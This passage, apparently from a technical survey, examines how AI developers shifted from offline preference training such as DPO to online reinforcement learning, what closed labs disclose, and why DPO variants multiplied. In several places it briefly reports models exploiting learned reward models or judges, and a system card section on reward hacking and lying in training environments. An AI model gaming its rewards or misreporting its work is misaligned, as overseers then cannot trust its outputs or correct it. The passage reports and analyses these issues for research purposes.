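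In 2025, Alibaba Cloud listed four training stages for Qwen3: a "cold start" of SFT on examples of long reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, a stage that combines thinking and non-thinking modes in one model, and general reinforcement learning. The order closely resembles R1's. Alibaba Cloud had moved checkable tasks from offline pairs to online training, and its list no longer includes DPO.

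The largest Qwen3 model scored 85.7% on AIME 2024, about six points more than R1, with roughly a third as many parameters. Alibaba also changed the pretraining and the data, so these scores don't isolate the online stage's contribution. Not every Qwen3 model depended on reinforcement learning. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, distillation from a stronger model clearly outperformed reinforcement learning and was more efficient. Verma puts the compute for Qwen's distillation at about a tenth of that for reinforcement learning.

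Alibaba has since become less open about its training. It released Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 without a technical report, and the DeepLearning.AI article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the training methods as undisclosed. Alibaba says only that it scaled up reinforcement learning environments and compute together. News18a reports that post-training for office and agent tasks used a unified reward system and a tool that balanced the data during training. Whether training still includes an offline preference stage is unknown.

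### Specialists and distillation in the reports of 2026

Reinforcement learning on one kind of task can damage skills a model learned earlier. Several developers now address this with on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained (the student) writes an answer and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for each next token.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and other areas, each with SFT followed by GRPO. It then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single student, with the loss

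$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. This is the KL divergence from the RLHF objective with a specialist in place of the reference model. Distillation replaced the stage in which DeepSeek had trained the previous model, V3.2, on a mixture of tasks with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says that it largely avoids the loss of performance common with such mixed training and with merging the weights of specialists.

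In *GLM-5* (2026), the last training stage is distillation, which is used to recover skills lost in earlier stages. The teachers are the final versions of the model from those stages, including reinforcement learning on reasoning and on general tasks. The developers kept GRPO's software but replaced each token's advantage with $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}/\pi_\theta)$. For example, if the student gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, their advantages are +0.41 and −1.39. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives one number for a whole answer. The method also needs only one answer per prompt.

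DeepSeek rejected this shortcut because estimates from single sampled tokens are noisy and often made training unstable. DeepSeek instead compares the two models' probabilities for all of the more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which requires much more complex software.

Moonshot AI's Kimi models have followed a similar path. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a joint reinforcement learning stage with real and synthetic environments. Third-party research notes on its successor, titled *Kimi K3*, list SFT, nine reinforcement learning experts for different combinations of subject and reasoning effort, and distillation from these experts. K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, has only a launch post. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot reports using substantially more reinforcement learning compute and training on hundreds of task domains at once.

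Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation from the larger Muse Spark before reinforcement learning gave consistently better results than going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning.

### Rufus-Air, an eight-stage recipe

These reports leave out much of what another team would need to repeat the work. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from Amazon, gives a fuller account. The team started from the pretrained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, and used public data without new human annotation. They ran SFT on 9 million examples, then seven stages of reinforcement learning: reasoning, coding, instruction following, general agent tasks, coding agents, search agents and finally RLHF. They did not use an offline preference stage.

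The order of the training stages depends on how easily the model can exploit each reward. Stages with reliable checks come first, and the preference reward comes last, so that the model has little time to learn to exploit it. One exception is instruction following, which an AI judge scores with a rubric. Chang and colleagues placed it early because the task is close to what the model already does, and they saw no serious exploitation. They also removed prompts that the model always solved and, in most stages, those it never solved, because these give GRPO no training signal.

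| Stage | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA, science questions | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Reasoning | AIME 2025 | 90.8 | 88.0 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| General agent | Tau2-Retail, customer service | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
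| RLHF | Arena-Hard 2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

The AIME score was highest right after SFT. The SFT data included solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models, so the model had already learned by imitation much of what those models had gained from reinforcement learning. The online stages helped more with instruction following and customer service. Chang and colleagues say that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than full experiments. The table also can't show whether a different order of stages would have worked as well.

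### Which developers still use an offline preference stage

| Model | Date | Post-training stages disclosed | Offline preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | SFT, DPO, GRPO | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | SFT and GRPO, twice each | No |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | SFT, reinforcement learning, mode fusion, reinforcement learning | None listed |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning, distillation | None listed |
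| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | Specialists with SFT and GRPO, distillation | No |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning experts, distillation | None listed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Unknown |
| Rufus-Air | September 2026 | SFT, seven reinforcement learning stages | No |

"None listed" means only that the published list of stages mentions none. Offline preference training has no visible role in the newest of these recipes. Teams with small budgets may still see a role for it. Verma, who worked with one or a few graphics processors, includes a recipe for a web agent that puts DPO between SFT and online reinforcement learning.

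### How well the reasons hold up

Automatic checks are the best-supported reason for the change. They need no annotators and are harder to exploit than a learned judge. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. However, developers can use the same checks to label pairs for online DPO.

Developers also hope that a model will discover methods that nobody demonstrated. R1-Zero learned to check its work and try other approaches, and during training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek argues that SFT on human solutions can limit this discovery, since people often leave out the checking and the false starts. But DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretrained model had already seen a lot of reasoning text. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made existing abilities more reliable,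 and Verma concluded the same from much smaller models.

The case against fixed data is stronger for agent tasks, because a recorded session contains only the replies of a website or a computer to particular commands. If the model sends a different command, only a live environment can provide the right reply. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends reinforcement learning to an orchestrator, a model that divides work among agents running in parallel. Rufus-Air's agent stages raised scores on their target tests by 1 to 10 points, but nobody trained the same model offline for comparison.

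Better infrastructure explains when developers moved to online training more than why they preferred it. In early 2025, DeepSeek had not yet applied large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering because running the tests took too long, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek-V3. For V4, DeepSeek built isolated environments for agents and a generation service that saves every token as the model writes it, so that an interrupted answer can continue where it stopped. Restarting interrupted answers from the beginning would have taught the model to write shorter answers, because those are more likely to finish before an interruption.

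### Tone and open-ended writing

No program can check whether a reply is tactful or a story is good, so developers still need preferences for such tasks. They now mostly use these preferences to train or guide a model that scores new answers during reinforcement learning.

For R1, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 helpfulness preference pairs, which would also have suited DPO. DeepSeek-V3 labeled the pairs, judging each one four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear preference and made the chosen and rejected answers similar in length overall. It trained a second reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

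DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage, because longer training led the model to exploit them. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that these rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. The final stage raised R1's score on Arena-Hard from 75.6% to 92.3%. Part of that gain may reflect what the benchmark's judge favors more than better answers, since DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to collect the preference judgments behind the rewards.

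Later reports describe replacing the single score with written reasoning. Kimi K2 judged its own answers to open-ended prompts against a rubric, alongside the checkable rewards. DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models for V4. Instead, the model evaluates answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations and gives very robust scores, but its description includes no figures to support that. A model that judges its own answers could also miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

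Rufus-Air scored 38.6% on creative writing before its RLHF stage, compared with 60.3% for the official GLM-4.5-Air, which started from the same pretrained model. RLHF closed about two thirds of the gap, but creative writing remained the only reported test on which Rufus-Air did worse than the official version.

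## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose about their methods

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have each published the order of training stages for at least some of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their flagship models, and they describe the training mostly in technical reports and system cards (documents on safety and capability tests that accompany a release). They often describe preference training there in no more than a sentence.

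### Zero points for describing the training stages

The most systematic outside check is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, for which researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities score AI developers on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. The group of seven that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 36.

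Part of the fall may be due to changes in the test. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the team changed the indicators and set stricter standards for several of them. But companies also cooperated less. The share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and in some cases a company stopped publishing information it had previously disclosed.

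Two indicators in Stanford CRFM's transparency reports are directly relevant to preference training. One gives a point for describing all training stages clearly and completely, and the other gives a point for explaining the objective of each stage. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, on the reasoning model o3, and the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, on Claude 4, show scores of zero on both indicators.

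A company could earn these points without revealing whether it uses PPO, GRPO or DPO. The Index team's sample answer for the first point lists five stages, one of them "RLHF", and the sample answer for the second explains that RLHF aligns outputs with human preferences.

A zero doesn't always mean that the company has published nothing, however. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* also has zeros for both indicators on Llama 4, with the entry "Not disclosed", although Meta had announced the order of Maverick's post-training stages in April 2025. Meta submitted that report itself, so the zeros may reflect how carefully a company filled in the form as well as how much it had published.

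Anthropic answered many of the Index's questions, including those on data, compute and training code, by saying the information is proprietary. IBM scored 95, so a company can answer nearly all of them. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much priority a company gives to transparency. IBM may also have less to lose from disclosure, since its Granite models don't compete with the most capable ones.

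### Anthropic's wording from Claude 4 to Fable 5.1

Anthropic's system cards became less specific about training methods between 2025 and 2026:

| Model | Date | Post-training methods named in the training description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Human feedback, Constitutional AI, training of selected character traits |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | RLHF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback |
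| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Later in 2026 | None |

In 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers by a list of written principles. In the original version, those judgements trained a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The Index team notes that Anthropic has not made clear whether its older descriptions apply to Claude 4.

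Anthropic states in the card for Opus 4.5 that post-training involved "a variety of techniques including" RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback. This is good evidence that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on preferences. The word "including" shows that the list is incomplete, so the other techniques could have included DPO. People also sometimes use "RLHF" loosely for any training on human preferences, including DPO.

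For Opus 5, Anthropic mentions only "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a document on how the model should behave. It uses nearly the same sentence for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had mentioned RLHF in November 2025, but its omission in July 2026 is not good evidence that the company stopped using it.

Judging by other parts of the same cards, Anthropic probably changed how it writes them more than how it trains the models. Both cards mention crowd workers who help improve the models through "preference selection", so Anthropic still collects human preferences. It does not say whether it uses them to train a reward model or directly in a loss like DPO's. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also has a section on reward hacking and lying in "RL environments".

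Anthropic sometimes describes an improvement without naming the training method behind it. When the Index team asked about training objectives, Anthropic replied that "each stage has numerous objectives that we do not exhaustively list out". It gave the example of an early version of Claude Opus 4 that sometimes answered child-related requests in too much detail before the user's intent was clear. Anthropic improved this by working with its fine-tuning team. SFT on better answers, DPO on preference pairs and reinforcement learning could each have produced the change. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*, from June 2026, lists the training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

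### OpenAI on o3 and gpt-oss

OpenAI described InstructGPT in detail in 2022, including the number of contractors and the number of prompts in each stage. For o3, released in April 2025, it mainly says that the o-series models "are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", meaning the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It also says that it increased the compute for this training by another order of magnitude. It does not disclose the algorithm, the source of the rewards or whether a preference stage came before or after this training.

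Stanford CRFM's report also quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained o3 to follow an instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions take precedence when they conflict. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse to identify people in images and to refuse high-risk biological requests without refusing harmless ones. It does not say how it trained these behaviors. Preference pairs could work well for this, since a refusal and a helpful answer to the same request make a natural pair.

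OpenAI also released two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In the model card, OpenAI gives details such as a learned bias in each attention head and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, but describes post-training much less precisely. OpenAI trained the models with reinforcement learning on chains of thought, using techniques similar to those for o3, but does not name the algorithm. This comparison supports the view that reinforcement learning was central to both o3 and the gpt-oss models, but provides no evidence about whether OpenAI used DPO.

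### Google's reports and its researchers' papers

Google discloses somewhat more. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, it lists SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning as stages of post-training. It also says it gave more compute to reinforcement learning, with rewards from automatic checks and from models that judge answers. This is similar to the open-weight recipes of the same year, which mostly used preferences to train or guide a judge. The report omits the reinforcement learning algorithm and the reward model's loss. Stanford CRFM also gave Google no points for basic information about the model, a category that includes its size, architecture and any teacher model used for distillation.

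Google discloses more in its reports on Gemma, its family of open models. For Gemma 2 (2024), it used SFT and then RLHF, with a reward model about ten times the size of the model being trained. For Gemma 3 (March 2025), it combined distillation from a larger model with reinforcement learning based on three of its own methods. One of them, BOND, trains a model so that a single answer is about as good as the best of several samples. Another averages the weights of several reward models, and the third averages the weights of several policies. The rewards came from human feedback, running code and known solutions to mathematics problems.

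Gemma 3 therefore learned from human preferences through reward models and newly generated answers, and Google describes no DPO stage. This is only limited evidence of how Google trains Gemini, because a small model can learn much of its behaviour from a larger one at the same company, and the largest model cannot. Google may also prefer to publish methods that it considers less sensitive.

Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote the papers on IPO and GPO, and also compared offline and online training with the IPO loss. Google therefore had people who could implement these losses and knew their weaknesses in detail, so if it doesn't use them in Gemini, unfamiliarity is not the reason.

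Papers by Google researchers on DPO variants don't show whether Google uses the methods. A product team may never try a method that a research group publishes, or may use it without saying so. The comparison's finding that fresh answers work better is also compatible with Google using an online version of IPO. Outsiders would see that method described only as reinforcement learning or preference training, if at all.

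### DPO as a product for OpenAI's customers

OpenAI has sold DPO to its customers since December 2024. On December 17, Microsoft (2024) announced DPO for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on its Azure cloud service, at the same price as SFT. By July 2025, Azure customers could also use it with the GPT-4.1 family, including its smallest model, according to Microsoft's *June Fine-Tuning Updates* (AliciaFrame, 2025).

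OpenAI's customers can upload preference pairs to train models with DPO. In its guide, OpenAI recommends the method for summaries that focus on the right things and for chat messages with the right tone and style. It advises customers to run SFT on some of the preferred answers first, the same order as in Zephyr's recipe. Customers can set $\beta$ between 0 and 2 or let OpenAI choose it. The service accepts only text, and the two versions of an example can differ only in the last answer.

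OpenAI's guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (June 2025) compares SFT, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a grader that scores new answers. It does not include IPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO. This is modest evidence that OpenAI saw no commercial need for these variants, although it might also have limited the options to keep the choice simple.

OpenAI's DPO product shows that the company has a working implementation and considered the method useful to paying customers. A customer that wants a chatbot with a certain tone may have a few thousand preference pairs and nobody to build a reward model, which makes DPO's simplicity attractive. That simplicity matters less to OpenAI, which can train reward models, generate answers at large scale and build environments for agents.

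OpenAI announced on May 7, 2026 that it was closing the service that lets customers start fine-tuning jobs themselves. According to its *Deprecations* list, organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. Active customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, unless OpenAI retires the underlying model earlier.

Neither the launch nor the closure is strong evidence of how OpenAI trains its own models. The closure covers the whole fine-tuning platform, including SFT, and does not suggest that OpenAI has stopped using SFT itself.

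### How much to infer from silence

A missing mention of DPO counts as evidence only to the extent that the company would have mentioned it. Suppose that the chance of a company using a method is $p$ before one reads its report, and that a company using the method would mention it with probability $m$. If the report doesn't mention it, the chance becomes

$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{not mentioned}) = \frac{p\,(1-m)}{p\,(1-m) + (1-p)}$$

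The absence of DPO from DeepSeek's published recipe for V4 is much stronger evidence that DPO wasn't used than its absence from the system card for Claude Opus 5. In an illustrative calculation, the chance that a developer used DPO starts at 50%. A detailed technical report that lists every training stage might mention DPO 90% of the time if it was used, so its omission would lower the chance to 9%. A system card with one sentence on post-training might mention it 10% of the time, so its omission would lower the chance only to 47%.

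Meta reported that DPO did better than PPO for Llama 3, and later explained why it had cut DPO back for Llama 4. The statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google quoted above contain no such comparison, so they are not evidence that these companies tested DPO or its variants and found them inferior.

Outside experts sometimes describe methods that the companies have not disclosed. In the RLHF Book's survey of June 2026, Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers write that in 2024 open recipes settled on SFT, DPO and RLVR, while closed recipes used "many stages of RLHF". Both know the field well, and their view is consistent with what Anthropic and Google have said about reinforcement learning. But they cite no document for the closed recipes, and some of those stages could have included DPO. The survey gives a more specific outline of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026. Microsoft trained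 three specialist models with reinforcement learning, combined them through SFT on their reasoning and finished with more reinforcement learning. The outline has no DPO stage, though it could omit a small one.

Common claims about the three companies therefore stand on very different ground:

| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning | OpenAI's own statement | Established |
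| Anthropic used reinforcement learning on human and AI feedback for Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's own statement | Established |
| Google used reward models and reinforcement learning for Gemini 2.5 | Google's own statement | Established |
| DPO was not the main method behind o3's reasoning | OpenAI credits reinforcement learning | Very likely |
| None of the three uses DPO in a flagship model | Lack of any mention | Unknown |
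| The three tested the variants and rejected them | None | Unsupported |
| One of the variants is part of a flagship model | None | Unsupported |

The established claims about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google concern particular models from 2025, and all three companies have since released newer ones. The best evidence for the claim that frontier developers have moved from offline preference training to online reinforcement learning still comes from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which published enough detail to show their training stages. Outsiders can tell that reinforcement learning is important at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not whether DPO was ever important enough there for the companies to have moved away from it.

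## The publication record and the incentives behind it

The papers that proposed DPO variants are public, so anyone can check their number, dates and authors. It is harder to establish why researchers wrote so many, because few have explained their motives in print. Outsiders also can't see whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google tried the variants.

### Counting the variants

Nobody has a complete list of DPO variants, and the available counts differ about tenfold or more because they measure different things. The strictest counts come from training libraries, which list a loss only after somebody has implemented it. PyTorch's *DPOLoss*, which follows an early version of Hugging Face's code, offers four losses. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* now offers 15, including DPO's original loss and the ordinary SFT loss. Li tested 20, again including the original.

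*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest count, citing about 150 works in its classification of the field. Many of these works don't propose a loss function. Some present methods for filtering noisy labels or choosing which answers people should compare next, and others examine how DPO suppresses harmful output.

For dates, the best source is Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists 20 papers under its DPO trainer and six related ones, such as KTO, ORPO and SimPO, under separate headings. Sorted by the month in which each first appeared as a preprint, the 26 papers fall into a short period:

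| Period | Papers |
|---|---|
| May to December 2023 | 5 |
| January to June 2024 | 16 |
| July to December 2024 | 4 |
| 2025 and later | 1 |

The first row includes the DPO paper itself. The index contains only papers that the library's contributors chose to add, so it is a better guide to when interest peaked than to when publication stopped. Researchers were still proposing new losses in late 2025, including AuxDPO in October and *InSPO* in December, and continued to do so in 2026.

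There are so many methods that some share an abbreviation. Liu and colleagues describe three methods called CPO, three called SPO, and a GRPO unrelated to DeepSeek's. This has caused confusion in later papers. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tests CPO as a DPO variant but cites a 2017 paper on constrained policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method with the same initials.

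### Authors at universities and companies

People often describe this literature as academic, but companies had a hand in much of it. These are the institutions behind nine of the variants discussed in earlier sections:

| Variant | Authors' institutions |
|---|---|
| IPO and GPO | Google DeepMind |
| KTO | Stanford University, Contextual AI |
| CPO | Johns Hopkins University, Microsoft |
| ORPO | KAIST, a South Korean university |
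| SimPO | University of Virginia, Princeton University |
| DiscoPOP | Sakana AI, University of Oxford, University of Cambridge |
| RainbowPO | Capital One, Columbia University |
| AlphaPO | LinkedIn |

Seven of the nine well-known methods have at least one author at a company. The nine are not a random sample, so the share among all variants could be quite different.

Company authorship also doesn't mean that a frontier developer needed the method. Capital One, a bank, uses its page on *RainbowPO* to promote a second variant as well, Alignment-Weighted DPO, which gives more weight to the most problematic parts of an answer. Companies like this adapt existing models to their own products and could have a practical use for a cheap training method. Their researchers also publish at the same conferences as academics, so the two groups share many incentives.

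### The cost of trying and the cost of checking

Cheap experiments are the best-documented cause of the wave. Li's roughly 240 training runs took about 235 processor-hours and cost about $705, or $3 per run. Li's models were small, but a full run like Zephyr's, with 16 processors for two to four hours, would cost about $100 to $190 at the same hourly price. Trying all 48 combinations of settings in SimPO's published ranges on one such model would cost roughly $5,000 to $9,000, which many university groups could afford.

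Testing whether a variant is better costs far more. At Li's price, the 651 GPU-days that Gorbatovski and colleagues used to compare eight losses come to about $47,000, and the 86,000 GPU-hours that Ahrabian and colleagues used come to about $258,000. These conversions are rough, since the groups may have used different processors, but the high costs explain why new variants accumulated faster than reliable comparisons.

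Starting work on DPO also took little time. Hugging Face's introductory example trains a small Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback with seven lines of code, and users can switch to another loss by changing one setting. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert prints the core of the DPO loss in four lines and says the method's most important effect is lowering the barrier to entry. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, cites the large supply of open data as one reason for working with DPO.

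Even the mathematics could be done quickly. The title of Cho's blog post *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …* suggests that Cho expected the fix to be quick. Cho had heard from students that DPO makes models prefer long answers for no good reason, and the post traces such problems to "basic calculus".

The available data probably also influenced which problems researchers chose. In spring 2024, Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* noted that academics had few preference datasets for reasoning and code, and none that had done for those subjects what UltraFeedback did for chat. It added that thumbs-up ratings, the data KTO needs, are easier to collect in industry but harder for academics to obtain. These limits would help explain why most papers tested chat ability with preference pairs, though the post doesn't draw that conclusion.

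### A ready-made form for a paper

A new loss function is enough for a paper. The paper identifies a defect in DPO, derives a loss that corrects it and includes a table in which the new loss scores highest. The related-work section of *InSPO* shows that this format was well established by late 2025. It describes what IPO, CPO, KTO and R-DPO each changed and, for most of them, the limitation the change was meant to remove.

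Surveys encouraged researchers to develop more variants. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, October 2024) said that future research should prioritize "more advanced DPO variants" that learn from finer-grained feedback and generalize at least as well as online RLHF. Even studies meant to compare existing methods often introduced another, such as LN-DPO from Ahrabian and colleagues and the combined loss in *RainbowPO*.

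Researchers have said that benchmark scores were part of the motivation. A 2024 Interconnects post said that people were mostly using preference training to raise scores on AlpacaEval and similar leaderboards, without comparable gains on tests that are harder to game. It criticized papers with implausible results whose models nobody went on to use, and said that many methods had "come and gone" within a few months. The methods that lasted, it said, would probably be those that produced useful models some months later.

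Reviewers of DPO papers plausibly reward novelty and reject null results, but this is an inference, since nobody seems to have studied those reviews. The best measurements come from other fields. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), by Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, followed 221 studies from the planning stage. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. If machine learning works similarly, many null results are never written up, so reviewers never see them.

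Some negative results are published where few people will look. In an appendix, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* reports that IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO at writing product reviews in a particular user's style, and that in several cases they did noticeably worse. The rest of the paper is about something else and uses ordinary DPO.

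Conferences accept sceptical comparisons, however. The study by Gorbatovski and colleagues appeared at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, and Google's 3,500-run comparison appeared in the industry track of a leading language-processing conference. The resources needed to do such work well may discourage authors more than the risk of rejection does.

### Little guidance from developers

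Researchers had few ways to learn which problems mattered to the companies training the largest models. Interconnects reported that, less than a year earlier, anyone explaining RLHF had to rely on OpenAI and Anthropic papers that outsiders could not reproduce. Seventeen months after ChatGPT's release, there was still no fully open replication of its fine-tuning.

The dates in Hugging Face's index fit this account. All 26 papers appeared before DeepSeek-R1, and 21 of them appeared before July 2024, when Meta described the repetition and abrupt endings it had seen with DPO in Llama 3. Most of these researchers therefore chose their problems before developers had published much about the problems they faced. Better information might have led the researchers to work on different problems, but this is a guess.

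Developers also faced different problems than the researchers who proposed new losses. Geng and Lambert call the losses of 2023 and 2024 the "Algorithm Zoo". A group without a full pipeline like Olmo 3's can test a new loss, but it cannot easily study how preference training interacts with the other stages.

There was some demand for DPO variants from industry. According to an Interconnects post, organizations reported better results after replacing DPO with KTO. The post gives no names or figures, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some variants had users that don't appear in frontier developers' technical reports. The post also casts doubt on KTO's published successes, listing a KTO-trained model from Contextual AI among those with scores "too good to be true".

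### GANs and metric learning

Machine learning has seen similar waves of variants before. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images by competing with a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. After the first GAN in 2014, researchers proposed many new loss functions. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Lucic and colleagues at Google compared several of them and found that most reached similar scores with enough tuning and repeated runs. They found no evidence that any of the newer ones consistently beat a version from the 2014 paper.

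Li cites the study by Lucic and colleagues as a precedent for finding no variant significantly better than DPO, and suggests that the pattern may hold for families of loss functions in general. But Lucic and colleagues searched for good settings for every method, whereas Li used default ones. The comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues is a closer match, though its result was less absolute, because pairwise losses beat pointwise ones in some tests.

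Metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, went through the same process. Over about four years, papers claimed large advances, often more than doubling the accuracy of ten-year-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many of these papers had compared a new loss on a stronger network with an old loss on a weaker one, or had tuned on the test data. Under equal conditions, the improvements were "marginal at best".

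In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt describe how authors often fail to identify where a gain comes from, and credit a new component when better tuning produced the improvement. The ORPO paper's comparison with DPO models trained at an unusually high learning rate is a good example. Lipton and Steinhardt also suggest causes, including the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers and rewards for short-term success.

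GANs, metric learning and preference training all have a compact loss that is easy to modify, a few shared benchmarks, and baselines that researchers proposing a new method have little reason to tune well. The Lucic and Musgrave studies make it more likely that many gains reported for DPO variants were overstated. They measured results, not motives, so they don't show that career incentives led to the DPO papers.

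### GRPO variants since 2025

A similar wave of variants appeared once the field turned to online reinforcement learning, so GRPO offers a partial test of the incentive explanation. Of the 21 entries Hugging Face lists under its GRPO trainer, one is the 2024 paper that introduced the method, 15 date from 2025, three date from early 2026, and two are techniques from blog posts. Swift, another training library, lists many of the same methods in its research section. Lambert recalls that work on DPO methods in 2024 felt as exciting as work on reinforcement learning did in 2025.

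The changes in GRPO variants are often as small as those in DPO variants. GRPO usually clips each token's probability ratio separately, while GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose a correct answer has four tokens with ratios of 1.5, 1, 1 and 1. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, GRPO clips only the first token. GSPO's ratio is 1.11, which is above its recommended upper limit of 1.0004, so it clips the whole answer. GMPO also uses a geometric mean but clips each token's ratio before taking it. LUSPO, a variant of GSPO, multiplies the loss for each answer by the answer's length.

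Unlike most DPO variants, several of these came from companies that were training large models with GRPO at the time:

| Variant | Date | Main change | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | March 2025 | Five changes, including a higher upper clipping limit | ByteDance, with Tsinghua University |
| CISPO | June 2025 | Limits a token's weight without dropping the token from the update | MiniMax |
| GSPO | July 2025 | One probability ratio per answer | Alibaba |
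| SAPO | November 2025 | Gradual reduction instead of clipping | Alibaba |
| Unnamed | December 2025 | Corrected KL estimate, and a mask for wrong answers the model has moved away from | DeepSeek |
| GDPO | January 2026 | Separate normalization for each kind of reward | NVIDIA |

MiniMax used CISPO to train its M1 model, Alibaba credits GSPO with improvements in Qwen3, and DeepSeek described its changes in its report on V3.2. CISPO is also used outside MiniMax, in the training recipe recommended in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a large study of how training results improve with compute.

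The pressure to publish therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Developers can use a loss function without a conference accepting it. Publishing has benefits for them, such as reputation and recruitment, but several of these changes address faults that appear in large training runs. For example, the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, so training that looks on-policy is slightly off-policy. Three entries in Hugging Face's list correct for this in different ways.

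The libraries also treat the two families differently. Hugging Face's DPO trainer still uses the original 2023 loss by default. *grpo trainer*, a third-party copy of the documentation for Hugging Face's GRPO trainer, lists eight loss options, with DAPO's as the default and the original marked "not recommended". Defaults reflect the maintainers' judgement and not a controlled test, but anyone who keeps the GRPO trainer's default settings is using a variant instead of the original.

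Some weaknesses of the DPO literature recurred in work on GRPO and related methods. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports that adding two simple techniques to the ordinary PPO loss outperformed GRPO and DAPO. *It Takes Two* (2025) found that GRPO with only two answers per prompt matched GRPO with 16, using much less computation, and derived a formal connection between GRPO and DPO. Comparisons can also mislead for familiar reasons, such as the choice of settings. In Li's tests at 1.5 billion parameters, a standard form of GRPO scored 58.0% and CISPO 5.2%. Li had set CISPO's upper limit to 1.2, whereas Hugging Face gives 5.0 for the scaling study's recipe, so CISPO's low score is probably due more to the setting than to the method.

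Popular methods with easily modified losses seem to attract variants, whether their users are academics or developers. Developers were more likely to adopt GRPO variants than DPO variants because they were already using GRPO at scale. By the time most DPO variants appeared, Meta was finishing the only published frontier-scale recipe built around offline preference pairs, and it switched to a different recipe within a year.

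### The case for writing the papers

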